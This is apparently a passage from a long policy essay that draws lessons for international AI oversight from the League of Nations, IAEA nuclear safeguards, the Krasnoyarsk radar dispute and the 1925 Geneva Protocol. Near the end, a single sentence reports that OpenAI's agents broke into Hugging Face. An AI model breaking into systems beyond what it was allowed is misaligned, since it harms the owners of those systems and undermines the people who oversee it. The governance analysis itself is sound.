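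Many people had great faith in the delay. According to White's *The League of Nations, autonomy and collective security*, David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, believed such a body would have prevented the war of 1914 because Germany would have had to explain itself first. The historian Alan Sharp recalls a harsher view, that the League was designed to stop the First World War and arrived five years late.

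Article 16 set the penalty for a member that went to war in breach of these promises. All the others undertook to cut off its trade, finance and personal contacts immediately, without waiting for a vote. The Council could only recommend military action. The economic threat was serious, because Article 16 made the blockade available as a weapon in peacetime. Nearly a million people had starved under wartime blockades, according to Maiolo and Robson's *The League of Nations* (2025).

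But the drafters had already weakened it. In early versions, Sharp writes, an offender would automatically have been at war with every other member. Wilson's secretary of state, Robert Lansing, pointed out that only Congress could declare war for the United States. The final text said only that the offender was "deemed to have committed an act of war", which left each government to choose its response. In 1921 the Assembly adopted guidelines that also let each member judge whether a breach had occurred. According to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia entry *League of Nations* (2019), this freedom and the need for unanimity in the Council together ended automatic sanctions.

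White thinks critics make too much of the unanimity rule. Under Article 15, the votes of the disputing parties didn't count, so a great power could not block a report on its own conduct. A permanent member of the UN Security Council, by contrast, can veto sanctions against itself. But the exception didn't apply to Article 11, which governments usually invoked first, and this mattered in Manchuria.

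### Guarantees or persuasion?

France wanted a League that could fight. Léon Bourgeois, one of its delegates in Paris, warned that without some military force the Covenant would become an ornate piece of literature. Wilson and the British delegate, Lord Robert Cecil, refused, and Cecil said they were relying on public opinion: "if we are wrong about that, then the whole thing is wrong". Geography explains much of the disagreement. France bordered Germany, while a Canadian senator told the Assembly in 1924 that his country was "a fire-proof house far from inflammable material".

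The most ambitious attempt to satisfy France was the Geneva Protocol of October 1924 on the peaceful settlement of disputes (not the 1925 Geneva Protocol on poison gas). It would have made arbitration compulsory and aggressors easier to identify. The Council would generally have presumed that the aggressor was the side that had refused arbitration or ignored the result, instead of investigating who had started the war. Sanctions would then have followed almost automatically.

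Britain rejected the Protocol in March 1925. Its armed services disliked a commitment with no obvious limit, and the Royal Navy would have had to enforce most blockades, possibly against American ships. Later that year Britain accepted a much narrower guarantee at Locarno, which covered only Germany's western borders.

A German proposal led to a convention on preventing war in September 1931. Its parties would accept the Council's instructions during a crisis, before anyone had decided who was to blame. The Council could order troops off foreign soil, draw lines that neither army might cross and send officials to check. If a government disobeyed and war followed, its disobedience would count as evidence that it had broken the Covenant, which would bring in sanctions under Article 16. This was a sensible way to connect prevention with punishment, and it required little of governments. The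 convention opened for signature eight days after Japan's army had begun to occupy Manchuria, and too few governments ratified it for it to take effect.

### Greece and Bulgaria, 1925

The convention was partly an attempt to make a general rule out of the League's most successful intervention. In October 1925, a shooting on the border between Greece and Bulgaria escalated until Greek troops had occupied several Bulgarian districts. Bulgaria appealed to the League, and on 23 October the Council's president, Aristide Briand of France, telegraphed both governments to stop. Greek commanders called off an offensive planned for the next morning.

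The Council met in Paris three days after the telegram. It refused to discuss who was right until Greece and Bulgaria had promised to stop fighting and withdraw their troops. It gave them 24 hours to issue the orders and 60 hours to complete the withdrawal, and British, French and Italian officers travelled to the border to watch. A commission of inquiry started work only after that. Within three weeks it had established who was responsible, set the compensation and suggested ways to avoid another clash. Greece paid Bulgaria the required 30 million leva, then about £45,000.

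Because of the order of events, Greece could not bargain with the land it had occupied, and neither government had to admit fault to stop fighting.

The League's handbook credits the Council's moral authority, but other historians think Greece backed down because it was afraid of sanctions. Nicholas Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* (2022), a history of sanctions between the wars, drew attention to threats that earlier accounts tended to overlook. Maiolo and Robson, who draw on the book, write that the threat of sanctions persuaded Greece to back down in 1925, as it had persuaded Yugoslavia to abandon an invasion of Albania in 1921. An essay on Bunk, an American history site, counts the same two successes. We can't know what Greece would have done without the threat, but it is easy to see why one would have worked. Greece had a long coast and needed foreign loans, including one the League had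 helped to arrange, and the countries sending the observers also had the strongest navies in the Mediterranean.

Greece had reason to feel unfairly treated. In 1923 Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu after the murder of an Italian officer. Britain and France took the dispute away from the League and gave it to a conference of Allied ambassadors, which made Greece pay Italy.

### Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

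On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers staged a small explosion beside a Japanese-controlled railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Their army used it as a pretext to seize Mukden and other towns overnight. China appealed to the Council under Article 11 three days later.

The Council again began by asking for a withdrawal, but this time it accepted a condition. Its resolution of 30 September noted Japan's assurance that the troops would go back as the safety of Japanese people and property allowed, which left Japan to decide when conditions were safe. In late October the other members tried to set a deadline, but Japan's vote against the resolution was enough to defeat it because the dispute was still under Article 11.

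In December the Council agreed to send a commission of inquiry, as Japan had proposed. *The League of Nations starts its “conciliation machinery”* explains that the commission was to supply information, not draw up a final settlement. The commission, chaired by the British peer Lord Lytton, reached Manchuria in April 1932, seven months after the explosion. By then Japan had set up a puppet state there called Manchukuo. The commission found that the Japanese army's actions on the first night were not legitimate self-defence, and proposed a self-governing Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report based on these findings, with only Japan voting against, and members agreed not to recognise Manchukuo. Japan announced the next month that it was leaving the League.

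The League did not impose sanctions on Japan, although popular accounts sometimes say it did. Members never applied Article 16 over Manchuria, and according to the League's handbook, the Council did not name an aggressor. The League's only measure against Japan was non-recognition, which Sharp calls a sanction, but Japan lost no trade as a result. Britain stopped arms exports to both China and Japan for about two weeks in early 1933. The embargoes that hurt Japan were mostly American, came in 1940 and 1941, and had nothing to do with the League.

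The handbook lists several reasons for the inaction. The two powers nearest to the fighting, the Soviet Union and the United States, were outside the League. Britain was in a financial crisis and hadn't finished its naval base at Singapore. France and Germany distrusted each other too much to act together in Asia. The inquiry was careful and largely right about the facts, but seventeen months passed between the appeal and the verdict, and the Japanese army advanced throughout.

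### Ethiopia, 1935 to 1936

Italy's attack on Ethiopia, then often called Abyssinia, left much less room for argument. After a clash near the border with Italian Somaliland, Ethiopia appealed to the League on 3 January 1935. Italian troops invaded nine months later, on 3 October. The League had spent those months on conciliation. The delay was meant to cool tempers, but it gave Benito Mussolini, the Italian dictator, time to ship an army to East Africa.

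The League then moved fast. On 7 October the Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, and the Assembly agreed within days. Public opinion helped, at least in Britain. Sharp reports that in an unofficial ballot of nearly 11 million people that year, about 94 percent of those who answered the question supported economic measures against an aggressor, and about 74 percent supported military ones.

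The sanctions took effect on 18 November. Members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. They also banned exports to Italy of rubber, tin, iron ore and several other materials, but not oil, coal or steel. Britain, which controlled the Suez Canal, left it open to Italian troopships.

Oil was the obvious omission from the sanctions, because the invasion depended on trucks and aircraft. *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) describes an oil embargo as potentially the most effective way to stop Italy. According to the handbook, members left oil out because Mussolini threatened war if they included it, and the threat was enough "whether genuine or not". Britain and France also still hoped for Italian help against Germany. In December their foreign ministers secretly agreed to offer Mussolini a large part of Ethiopia, but the plan leaked.

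The League also didn't control the oil supply. The United States was the world's largest producer, and the Senate refused to let President Roosevelt impose an embargo, according to The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?*. In February 1936 a League committee of experts estimated that an oil embargo would take three to three and a half months to work if American companies sold Italy no more than usual. If League members had embargoed oil in November and the Americans had cooperated, the Italian army might have run short before its decisive victories at the end of March. A CIA review of Mulder's book says that Mussolini was later relieved that the embargo never came. A coal embargo was less promising. The working paper *1935 sanctions against Italy* uses industrial census data to show that Italian industry would have survived one.

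Nobody has a reliable figure for what the sanctions cost Italy. They inflicted "serious loss", in the handbook's words, mainly because Italy could export less and had to pay for imports with its gold and foreign currency. The government collected wedding rings from Italian women to replace some of the gold. In October 1936 it devalued the lira by about 40 percent, but the cost of the war and France's recent devaluation may also have contributed to that decision. The sanctions probably helped Mussolini at home, where he blamed foreigners for the hardship, as EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* notes.

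Italy won the war, and its troops entered Addis Ababa, Ethiopia's capital, on 5 May 1936. The League lifted the sanctions on 15 July, while Italy still held the country.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* also stresses the unintended consequences of sanctions in Mulder's account. In his account, the most serious was that the threat of blockade encouraged Germany, Italy and Japan, which feared they might be next, to make themselves independent of foreign supplies, partly by conquering places that had them. All three had other reasons for conquest, so it is hard to know how much the threat added. But when sanctions hurt a country without stopping it, other countries can learn how to prepare for them.

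### Arms inspectors in Germany

Territorial disputes are an imperfect guide for an AI body, whose work would be closer to controlling dangerous goods. Governments between the wars tried that too, first in Germany. The peace treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men and prohibited tanks, submarines and military aircraft. From 1920, several hundred Allied officers inspected barracks and factories and supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of guns.

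The inspectors achieved a great deal but also missed a lot. German officers hid weapons and trained pilots in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no right to go. Germany largely stopped cooperating when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, its industrial region, in January 1923, and no general inspection took place until the autumn of 1924. That inspection found so many breaches that the Allies postponed withdrawing their troops from the Cologne area, one of the few cases in this period of a penalty tied directly to an inspection.

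The penalty ended after Locarno, when relations improved and the troops left Cologne. In early December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed the German army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union. Within days the Allies agreed to withdraw the inspectors anyway, by 31 January 1927. They knew about the cheating but had decided that good relations with Germany mattered more, which is close to what Fred Iklé later predicted injured countries would do. The League's Council inherited a right to order investigations in Germany by majority vote, but never ordered one.

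The Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, and by 1933 governments there broadly agreed on a standing commission to supervise arms limits in every country, including Germany's former enemies. France wanted regular inspections that didn't depend on a complaint, and a promise of action if inspectors found a violation. Britain was reluctant to make that promise. Maiolo and Robson add that French officials also proposed an armed League force, which they didn't expect to get, to push Britain and the United States into defending France. In October 1933 the Western powers suggested several years of supervision before they cut their own heavy weapons. Hitler took Germany out of the conference, and the inspectorate was never created.

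### The Opium Board

The League had more success in controlling drugs. In the early 1920s, its experts estimated that factories were making about ten times the amount of opium and cocaine products that the world needed for medicine and science. The surplus was presumably going to addicts. A 1925 convention required an import certificate for each shipment and created the Permanent Central Opium Board, whose eight members could not hold posts that made them dependent on their governments.

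The Board worked much like an auditor, checking the quarterly import and export figures that governments sent it. If one country reported selling 60 kilograms of morphine to another, and the buyer reported receiving 40, the Board knew that 20 kilograms were unaccounted for and which governments to question. It could also see when a country was accumulating more drugs than its doctors could use. It would first ask that country for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could inform the other governments and recommend that they stop exporting drugs there.

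A second convention, in 1931, added annual estimates. Each government stated how much it would need, and a separate supervisory body examined the figure. If a government sent nothing, that body made the estimate itself. Imports could not exceed the estimate. More than sixty states ratified the convention.

Legal factories largely stopped supplying the illegal trade, but secret ones replaced them. By 1938, according to the handbook, these had become the main source of illegal drugs, because traffickers could set them up quickly in places with little policing. The Board could audit only the trade that governments reported. But it had advantages that the Council lacked. Its penalty was limited and directly related to the offence, and no government had to risk a war to impose it. Few countries openly defended the illegal trade, although several made money from it. The League's other technical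 work also lasted better than its peacekeeping. *The League of Nations and Visions of World Order* (Tsagourias, 2020) notes that specialised agencies took more than half of the budget by the late 1930s and survived the League's collapse.

### Did conciliation work only on the weak?

According to the encyclopedia entry, the Council successfully settled five of the 24 disputes that came before it between 1921 and 1936, all five between small or medium-sized countries. Six remained unresolved, and the other 13 presumably ended in partial settlements or were settled elsewhere. The best-known cases fit the pattern fairly well.

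| Dispute | Side under pressure | Great powers | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Åland Islands, 1920–21 | Finland and Sweden | Agreed | None | Both accepted the Council's decision |
| Albania, 1921 | Yugoslavia | Britain took the lead | Threatened | Yugoslavia withdrew |
| Corfu, 1923 | Italy | Unwilling to confront Italy | None | Italy left after Greece paid |
| Greek border, 1925 | Greece | Agreed | Threatened | Greece withdrew and paid |
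| Manchuria, 1931–33 | Japan | Divided or outside the League | None | Japan kept Manchuria |
| Chaco, 1932–35 | Bolivia and Paraguay | Mostly uninvolved | Arms embargo | The war lasted three years |
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy | Divided | Partial trade sanctions | Italy conquered Ethiopia |

The strength of the offender and the unity of the great powers predict these results better than the choice between talking and punishing. Conciliation failed against Japan, and so did sanctions against Italy. Both methods worked better with small countries, but the League could usually threaten those countries if talks failed, so their compliance isn't evidence that talks alone work. Threats also worked outside the League. In a Hoover Institution interview, Mulder cites Spain in 1940, when Britain and the United States helped keep General Franco out of the war by threatening to cut off oil.

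The Åland Islands dispute is the best case for conciliation by itself. The islands belonged to Finland, but most of the 25,000 islanders spoke Swedish and wanted to join Sweden. The League's Council sent investigators, left the islands with Finland, and obtained protection for the islanders' language and a ban on fortifications. Finland and Sweden could both accept this without losing face because the proposal came from a third party. Conciliation helped them settle the dispute, but neither had seriously considered going to war.

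The Chaco War shows that small states could ignore the League too. Bolivia and Paraguay fought over a large, thinly populated region, and each wanted almost all of it. In 1934 many governments banned arms sales to both countries. Bolivia then accepted the League's terms but Paraguay refused, so in early 1935 some of these governments lifted the ban for Bolivia alone. Paraguay responded by leaving the League. The fighting ended that June, when both armies were exhausted and a group of countries in the Americas brokered a truce.

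Historians draw different lessons from the League. White argues that the Covenant gave it enough independence to provide collective security, and that its members failed to use that independence. Sharp puts more weight on the design, arguing that a small country could not base its defence on a guarantee that each government could interpret for itself. These views are partly compatible, because governments wrote the loophole that they later used. Maiolo and Robson reject the question, because they think the League existed to keep the victors of 1918 on top and was, by that standard, a "near-total security success". They are right that sanctions mostly disciplined the weak. But "success" seems the wrong word, because two of those victors, Italy and Japan, ended up fighting the others in a war that killed more than sixty million people.

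After Ethiopia, the members spent two years discussing how to reform the Covenant. Some wanted fewer members with stricter duties. Others thought the League could do nothing unless every state belonged, and would have accepted looser duties to bring them all in. Most governments were somewhere in between and preferred to wait.

### The League in the AI debate

Few writers on AI have discussed the League as a precedent at any length. Most, like Støre, draw the comparison with the nuclear agency instead. The historian Waqar Zaidi, who has studied interwar plans to put aviation under international control, comes closest to an exception. But when Zaidi and the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe drew lessons for AI in 2021, their main case was also nuclear. They used the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

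The parallel between the League and an AI body is closest on membership. League members could not cut off Italy's oil while the United States, the largest producer, was not a member. A group of middle powers that tried to penalise an American AI company would be in a worse position, because the United States would be both the main supplier and the offender's home government.

The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to establishing the facts. An invasion happens in public, so the Council could name Italy as the aggressor within four days. A breach of an AI agreement would probably look more like the explosion in Manchuria, with a disputed cause and evidence held by the accused. An inquiry that took seventeen months would be too slow, since a developer could train and release another model in that time. The procedure of 1925 would suit AI better. The company would suspend the model first,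 without admitting fault, and the investigation and any compensation would come afterwards. However, Greece obeyed such an order partly because it was weak, and the leading AI developers are based in powerful countries.

For routine control, the Opium Board is a more useful model than the Council. AI chips are physical goods that a few companies make, and governments could compare export figures with import figures much as the Board did for morphine. The method would not work for the AI models themselves, because anyone who has the files can copy them without shipping anything.

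## What happens after nuclear inspectors find a violation?

Nuclear inspectors use much the same bookkeeping as the Opium Board did, but they can also visit factories and measure the material there. They work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers. All its other members promise not to build nuclear weapons, and must let the agency check that nobody is diverting their nuclear material for weapons. This system of accounts and inspections is called safeguards. It has exposed several governments that broke their promise, but what happened to them afterwards depended mostly on other governments.

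### How inspectors keep track of uranium

A country starts by declaring all its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Each plant keeps accounts, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements. Suppose a plant begins the year with 300 kg of uranium, receives 100 kg and ships 120 kg. It should have 280 kg left. If inspectors find only 277 kg, the operator has to explain the other 3 kg:

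missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A small gap may only be a measurement error, but in a large plant even a small error matters. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1 percent could lose track of 80 kg. Inspectors also put tamper-proof seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. By its own count, the IAEA installed 25,600 seals and maintained 1,414 cameras in one year in the early 2020s.

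Accounts and cameras reveal little about places that a government has kept secret, but environmental samples can help. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories check for particles of uranium or plutonium. Uranium particles show how far somebody has enriched the uranium, or raised its share of uranium-235, the form that bombs need. Cleaning a building rarely removes every particle, so samples can expose work that ended years earlier.

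The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement that the agency introduced in 1997, gives inspectors wider access. A country that accepts it must also describe its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its factories for sensitive equipment. Inspectors can ask to see such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. In the year of those seal and camera counts, 140 of the 189 countries with safeguards agreements had the Protocol in force.

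### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Inspectors report to the agency's director general, who reports to a 35-country Board of Governors. The Board decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement, and no member has a veto. In *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, Findlay (2020) compares this process to an impeachment, because "the language is judicial but the proceedings are political". India, for example, had usually been lenient towards Iran but began voting against it in 2005, while seeking a nuclear agreement with the United States.

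If the Board finds a breach, the agency's statute requires the Board to report it to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

The agency's own penalties are small. It can withdraw technical help and suspend a country's rights as a member. In June 1994 the Board cut off most technical help to North Korea, and three days later North Korea left the agency. Findlay points out that this left the agency with few ways to bring North Korea back into compliance. He thinks governments keep enforcement clauses vague because the clauses might one day be used against them.

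### Four hidden programmes

| Country | Secret work began | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Early 1980s | Special inspections after its defeat in 1991 | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea | About 1989 | The agency's samples in 1992 | An eight-year freeze, then withdrawal and a nuclear test |
| Libya | Early 1980s | Its own disclosure in 2003, after secret talks | It gave up the programme |
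| Iran | 1985 | An exiled opposition group in 2002 | Sanctions, a deal, American withdrawal and war |

The agency's most embarrassing case was Iraq, where inspectors had regularly visited Tuwaitha, the main declared nuclear site, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there. After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. That June, a team photographed trucks leaving a military base with huge magnets for enriching uranium, and soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. The Board found Iraq in breach in July, and inspectors spent the next few years destroying or removing what they found. They could do this because Iraq had lost a war and was under a nearly total trade embargo, and an AI body could not expect to put anyone in that position.

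In March 2003 the agency told the Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies still invaded within two weeks, and their own search afterwards found no revived programme either.

North Korea is the only one of the four that the agency first caught through its ordinary inspections. In 1992 it let inspectors in and declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The inspectors' samples showed that it had extracted plutonium on several occasions, so it probably had more than it declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites where it suspected North Korea was storing waste from the extraction. North Korea announced the next month that it would leave the treaty. The agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council, but China opposed sanctions and the Council only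 asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal.

The United States then negotiated directly. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under the agency's supervision in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze held until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in October 2006. The agency had caught the violation early, but every possible response was unattractive. A war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery, and sanctions needed China's support. Still, the freeze stopped plutonium production at the main site for eight years.

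Libya had bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, and the inspectors had missed the purchases. In March 2003 Libyan officials approached Britain about giving up the programme. That October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and in December Libya announced that it would disarm. The Board found a breach but reported it to the Security Council only for information, and praised Libya's cooperation. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004.

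The invasion of Iraq probably frightened Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, but he had been trying to end his country's isolation since the 1990s. Libya is at least a partial exception to Miller's finding that sanctions fail against programmes already under way. It is also a discouraging example for other governments considering disarmament. In 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, whom they then killed, and North Korea said the West had tricked Libya into disarming.

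### The Iran deal

After an opposition group revealed two of Iran's secret sites, inspectors established that the country had hidden its enrichment work for 18 years. The IAEA's Board found a breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 while the sanctions were in force.

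The sanctions did help bring about negotiations, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, which is enough for a power station but far below the roughly 90 percent needed for a bomb. It could keep only 300 kg of this uranium and run about 5,000 centrifuges. The aim was to extend Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, to around a year. Before the deal, the American estimate was two or three months.

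Iran also accepted unusually thorough inspections. The agency could monitor uranium from the mine onwards and watch the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, and any dispute over access to a suspicious site had to end within 24 days.

The deal also set a penalty for serious non-performance. If one of the other parties complained of it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief, but could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

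The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. According to Wasil, the administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much and had weak inspections, which the deal's supporters disputed. The renewed American sanctions took away most of what Iran had gained. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then broke them one after another. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent.

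The nuclear deal with Iran worked while Iran benefited from it and inspectors could check that Iran was keeping its commitments. But some of the deal's main limits would have expired after 10 to 15 years, so nobody can know whether Iran would have stayed within them permanently.

### Iran since June 2025

The agency had meanwhile spent years asking Iran about uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), names three undeclared sites from a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Much of the offence was therefore old, but Iran had cleaned up the sites and given explanations the agency did not find credible. UN Geneva (2025) reported that Iran responded to the resolution by announcing a new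 enrichment plant.

Israel began bombing Iran the day after the vote, and the United States joined on 22 June. Israel had been preparing for months, so the vote can't have caused the attack, although Iranian officials accused the agency of supplying a pretext. By then Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten, the figure given in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

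Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. In August, Britain, France and Germany used the deal's penalty clause, and the UN sanctions returned in late September. The clause worked as its drafters intended, except that Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. Also in September, Iran and the agency agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. The Board passed another critical resolution in November, and Iran cancelled the procedure in response (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

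The IAEA's statute requires its Board to report breaches to the Security Council, but the Board took fifteen months to report the Iranian breach found in June 2025. The UK government (2026) explained that members had wanted to give Iran time to change course. The Board voted to report the breach on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

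By then Israel and the United States had started a second war, attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on 18 June but missed its August deadline for a final agreement. The two governments also disagreed about what the interim deal meant for inspections. Scripps News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that Grossi expected his staff to visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said they could come only after a final deal.

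As of early December 2026, inspectors have no access to the bombed sites. They had returned to many undamaged plants by November 2025, but stopped all visits in February 2026 because of the war. Since then they have visited only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* describes a November report in which the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. The agency doesn't know exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant is, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while the United States threatens more strikes. Iran is partly bargaining, but it also has the fear Coe and Vaynman describe, that an inspector's report on a surviving stockpile would show an enemy what to bomb.

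The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, which must have set the programme back. They also caused the agency to lose track of Iran's enriched uranium. In June 2025, its estimate of the stockpile was precise to a tenth of a kilogram. A year later, Grossi told the Board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" because it could no longer trace the material from one check to the next (IAEA, 2026). The agency believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, but it can't check.

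### Private talks about a Siberian radar

The United States and the Soviet Union handled suspected breaches more quietly. Their 1972 treaty on missile defences led to the Standing Consultative Commission, in which officials from both countries met in private at least twice a year. In the 1970s it settled several complaints without requiring either government to admit a violation. For example, American officials objected that Soviet crews were using an air-defence radar in missile tests, and the activity soon stopped. Soviet officials objected to shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites, and the Americans later made the shelters smaller.

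In 1983 American satellites spotted a more serious problem, a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, so that they would be of little use in defending the interior. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Americans raised it in the Commission that autumn. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites, and the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation in January 1984.

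The talks then made almost no progress for years. In 1987 the Soviet Union let members of the US Congress look around the site, and it also stopped construction. The United States said it would not sign a new treaty on long-range missiles while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to demolish it, and a month later he admitted to his own parliament that it had violated the 1972 treaty.

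Private talks worked well for misunderstandings and minor breaches, but resolving the Krasnoyarsk violation also took a change of Soviet leadership and the threat of losing a treaty that the new leaders wanted. The six-year delay did limited harm because the radar never went into operation. The Commission also had the advantage that each government could photograph the evidence from space. An AI version would lack this advantage because a satellite can find a data centre but can't show which model is running inside.

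### What AI writers take from the record

Wasil, who works on AI and national security, thinks the nuclear record supports inspection but gives reason to worry about how governments respond to violations. Governments can accept facts from inspectors that they would not accept from a rival. The response depends on the major powers, which may protect an ally or, like the United States in 2018, abandon an agreement themselves. He adds that an AI agreement might only have to last until researchers learn to control very advanced systems, perhaps in a joint international laboratory.

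By that standard, North Korea's eight-year freeze looks less like a failure. But a delay is useful only if somebody takes advantage of the time, and the freeze ended with the underlying dispute unresolved. The Iran strikes, which happened after Wasil wrote in 2024, make the second half of his argument look stronger.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, favours creating an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran in June 2025, he says that such a body would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. The IAEA largely had comparable access and a similar reputation in Iran, and few people doubted its main conclusions, but this did not prevent a war. An inspectorate can't tell governments what to do about a country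 that refuses to follow the rules, or about a danger that the rules don't cover.

He also describes a "last mile" problem. Everyone could see that Iran was enriching uranium on a large scale, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether it had decided to build a bomb. Similarly, inspectors might track the world's ten largest data centres but not the top thousand. They might also miss that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it slowed research.

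The nuclear procedure would also be far too slow for AI if breakout times are short. Even a year's warning would have run out before the Board sent its 2025 finding to the Security Council. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take months and others only hours or seconds, and that nobody yet knows which will matter most.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A common criticism of the analogy in this literature is that AI is largely software. Nuclear accounting, like the Opium Board's method, would miss a copied model because the original stays in place and the books show no gap. Environmental sampling also has no obvious equivalent for AI. Uranium particles survived for years at Iran's abandoned sites, but a developer may be able to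 delete a model and the records of its use.

Many writers would therefore monitor the chips. Brundage thinks this would be easier than monitoring nuclear supplies, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips and another, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines TSMC needs. But Hatz notes that chips aren't radioactive, which makes hidden ones harder to detect, and that controlling them does little once somebody has published a finished model. The agency's 25 kg threshold is also based on physics, while a threshold for compute would have to keep changing because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount.

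The other differences are more political. AI has uses throughout the economy, which again raises Vaynman and Volpe's problem of inspectors seeing too much. Private companies lead the work, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Governments also have not had a shared shock from AI like the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz wrote this a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which alarmed many governments but killed nobody.

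Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because we can learn from why a nuclear method would fail for AI. It also gives people a vocabulary for discussing rivalry and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. This seems right for the accounting methods, some of which could apply to chips, but the nuclear membership rules are less reassuring. Compulsory safeguards on all nuclear material apply only to countries that promised not to have the bomb. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI body that copied this arrangement would have no automatic right to inspect most of the companies that build frontier models.

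## Is it enough to ban the use of a weapon, as the first chemical treaty did?

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of gas in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans making and keeping it, and gives no member a privileged status like that of the five nuclear powers. The United States and Russia had to declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors, just as Albania did. Because both treaties cover the same weapons, comparing them is a fairly direct test of how much a ban on use can achieve by itself.

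### A ban without inspectors

Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War and injured about a million more. The parties to the Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, promised not to use poisonous gases or bacteria against one another in war. They could still invent and manufacture new gases, fill shells with them and train soldiers to fire them. The Protocol created no inspectors or penalties, and it gave nobody the job of hearing complaints.

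Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many others also attached reservations, which limit what a country accepts in a treaty. They kept the right to use gas against countries that hadn't joined and against any enemy that used it first. In practice, they had promised only not to use gas first. A government that relied on the threat of retaliation needed a stock of gas, and no outsider could tell that stock from one meant for an attack. The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

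### How the promise held up in war

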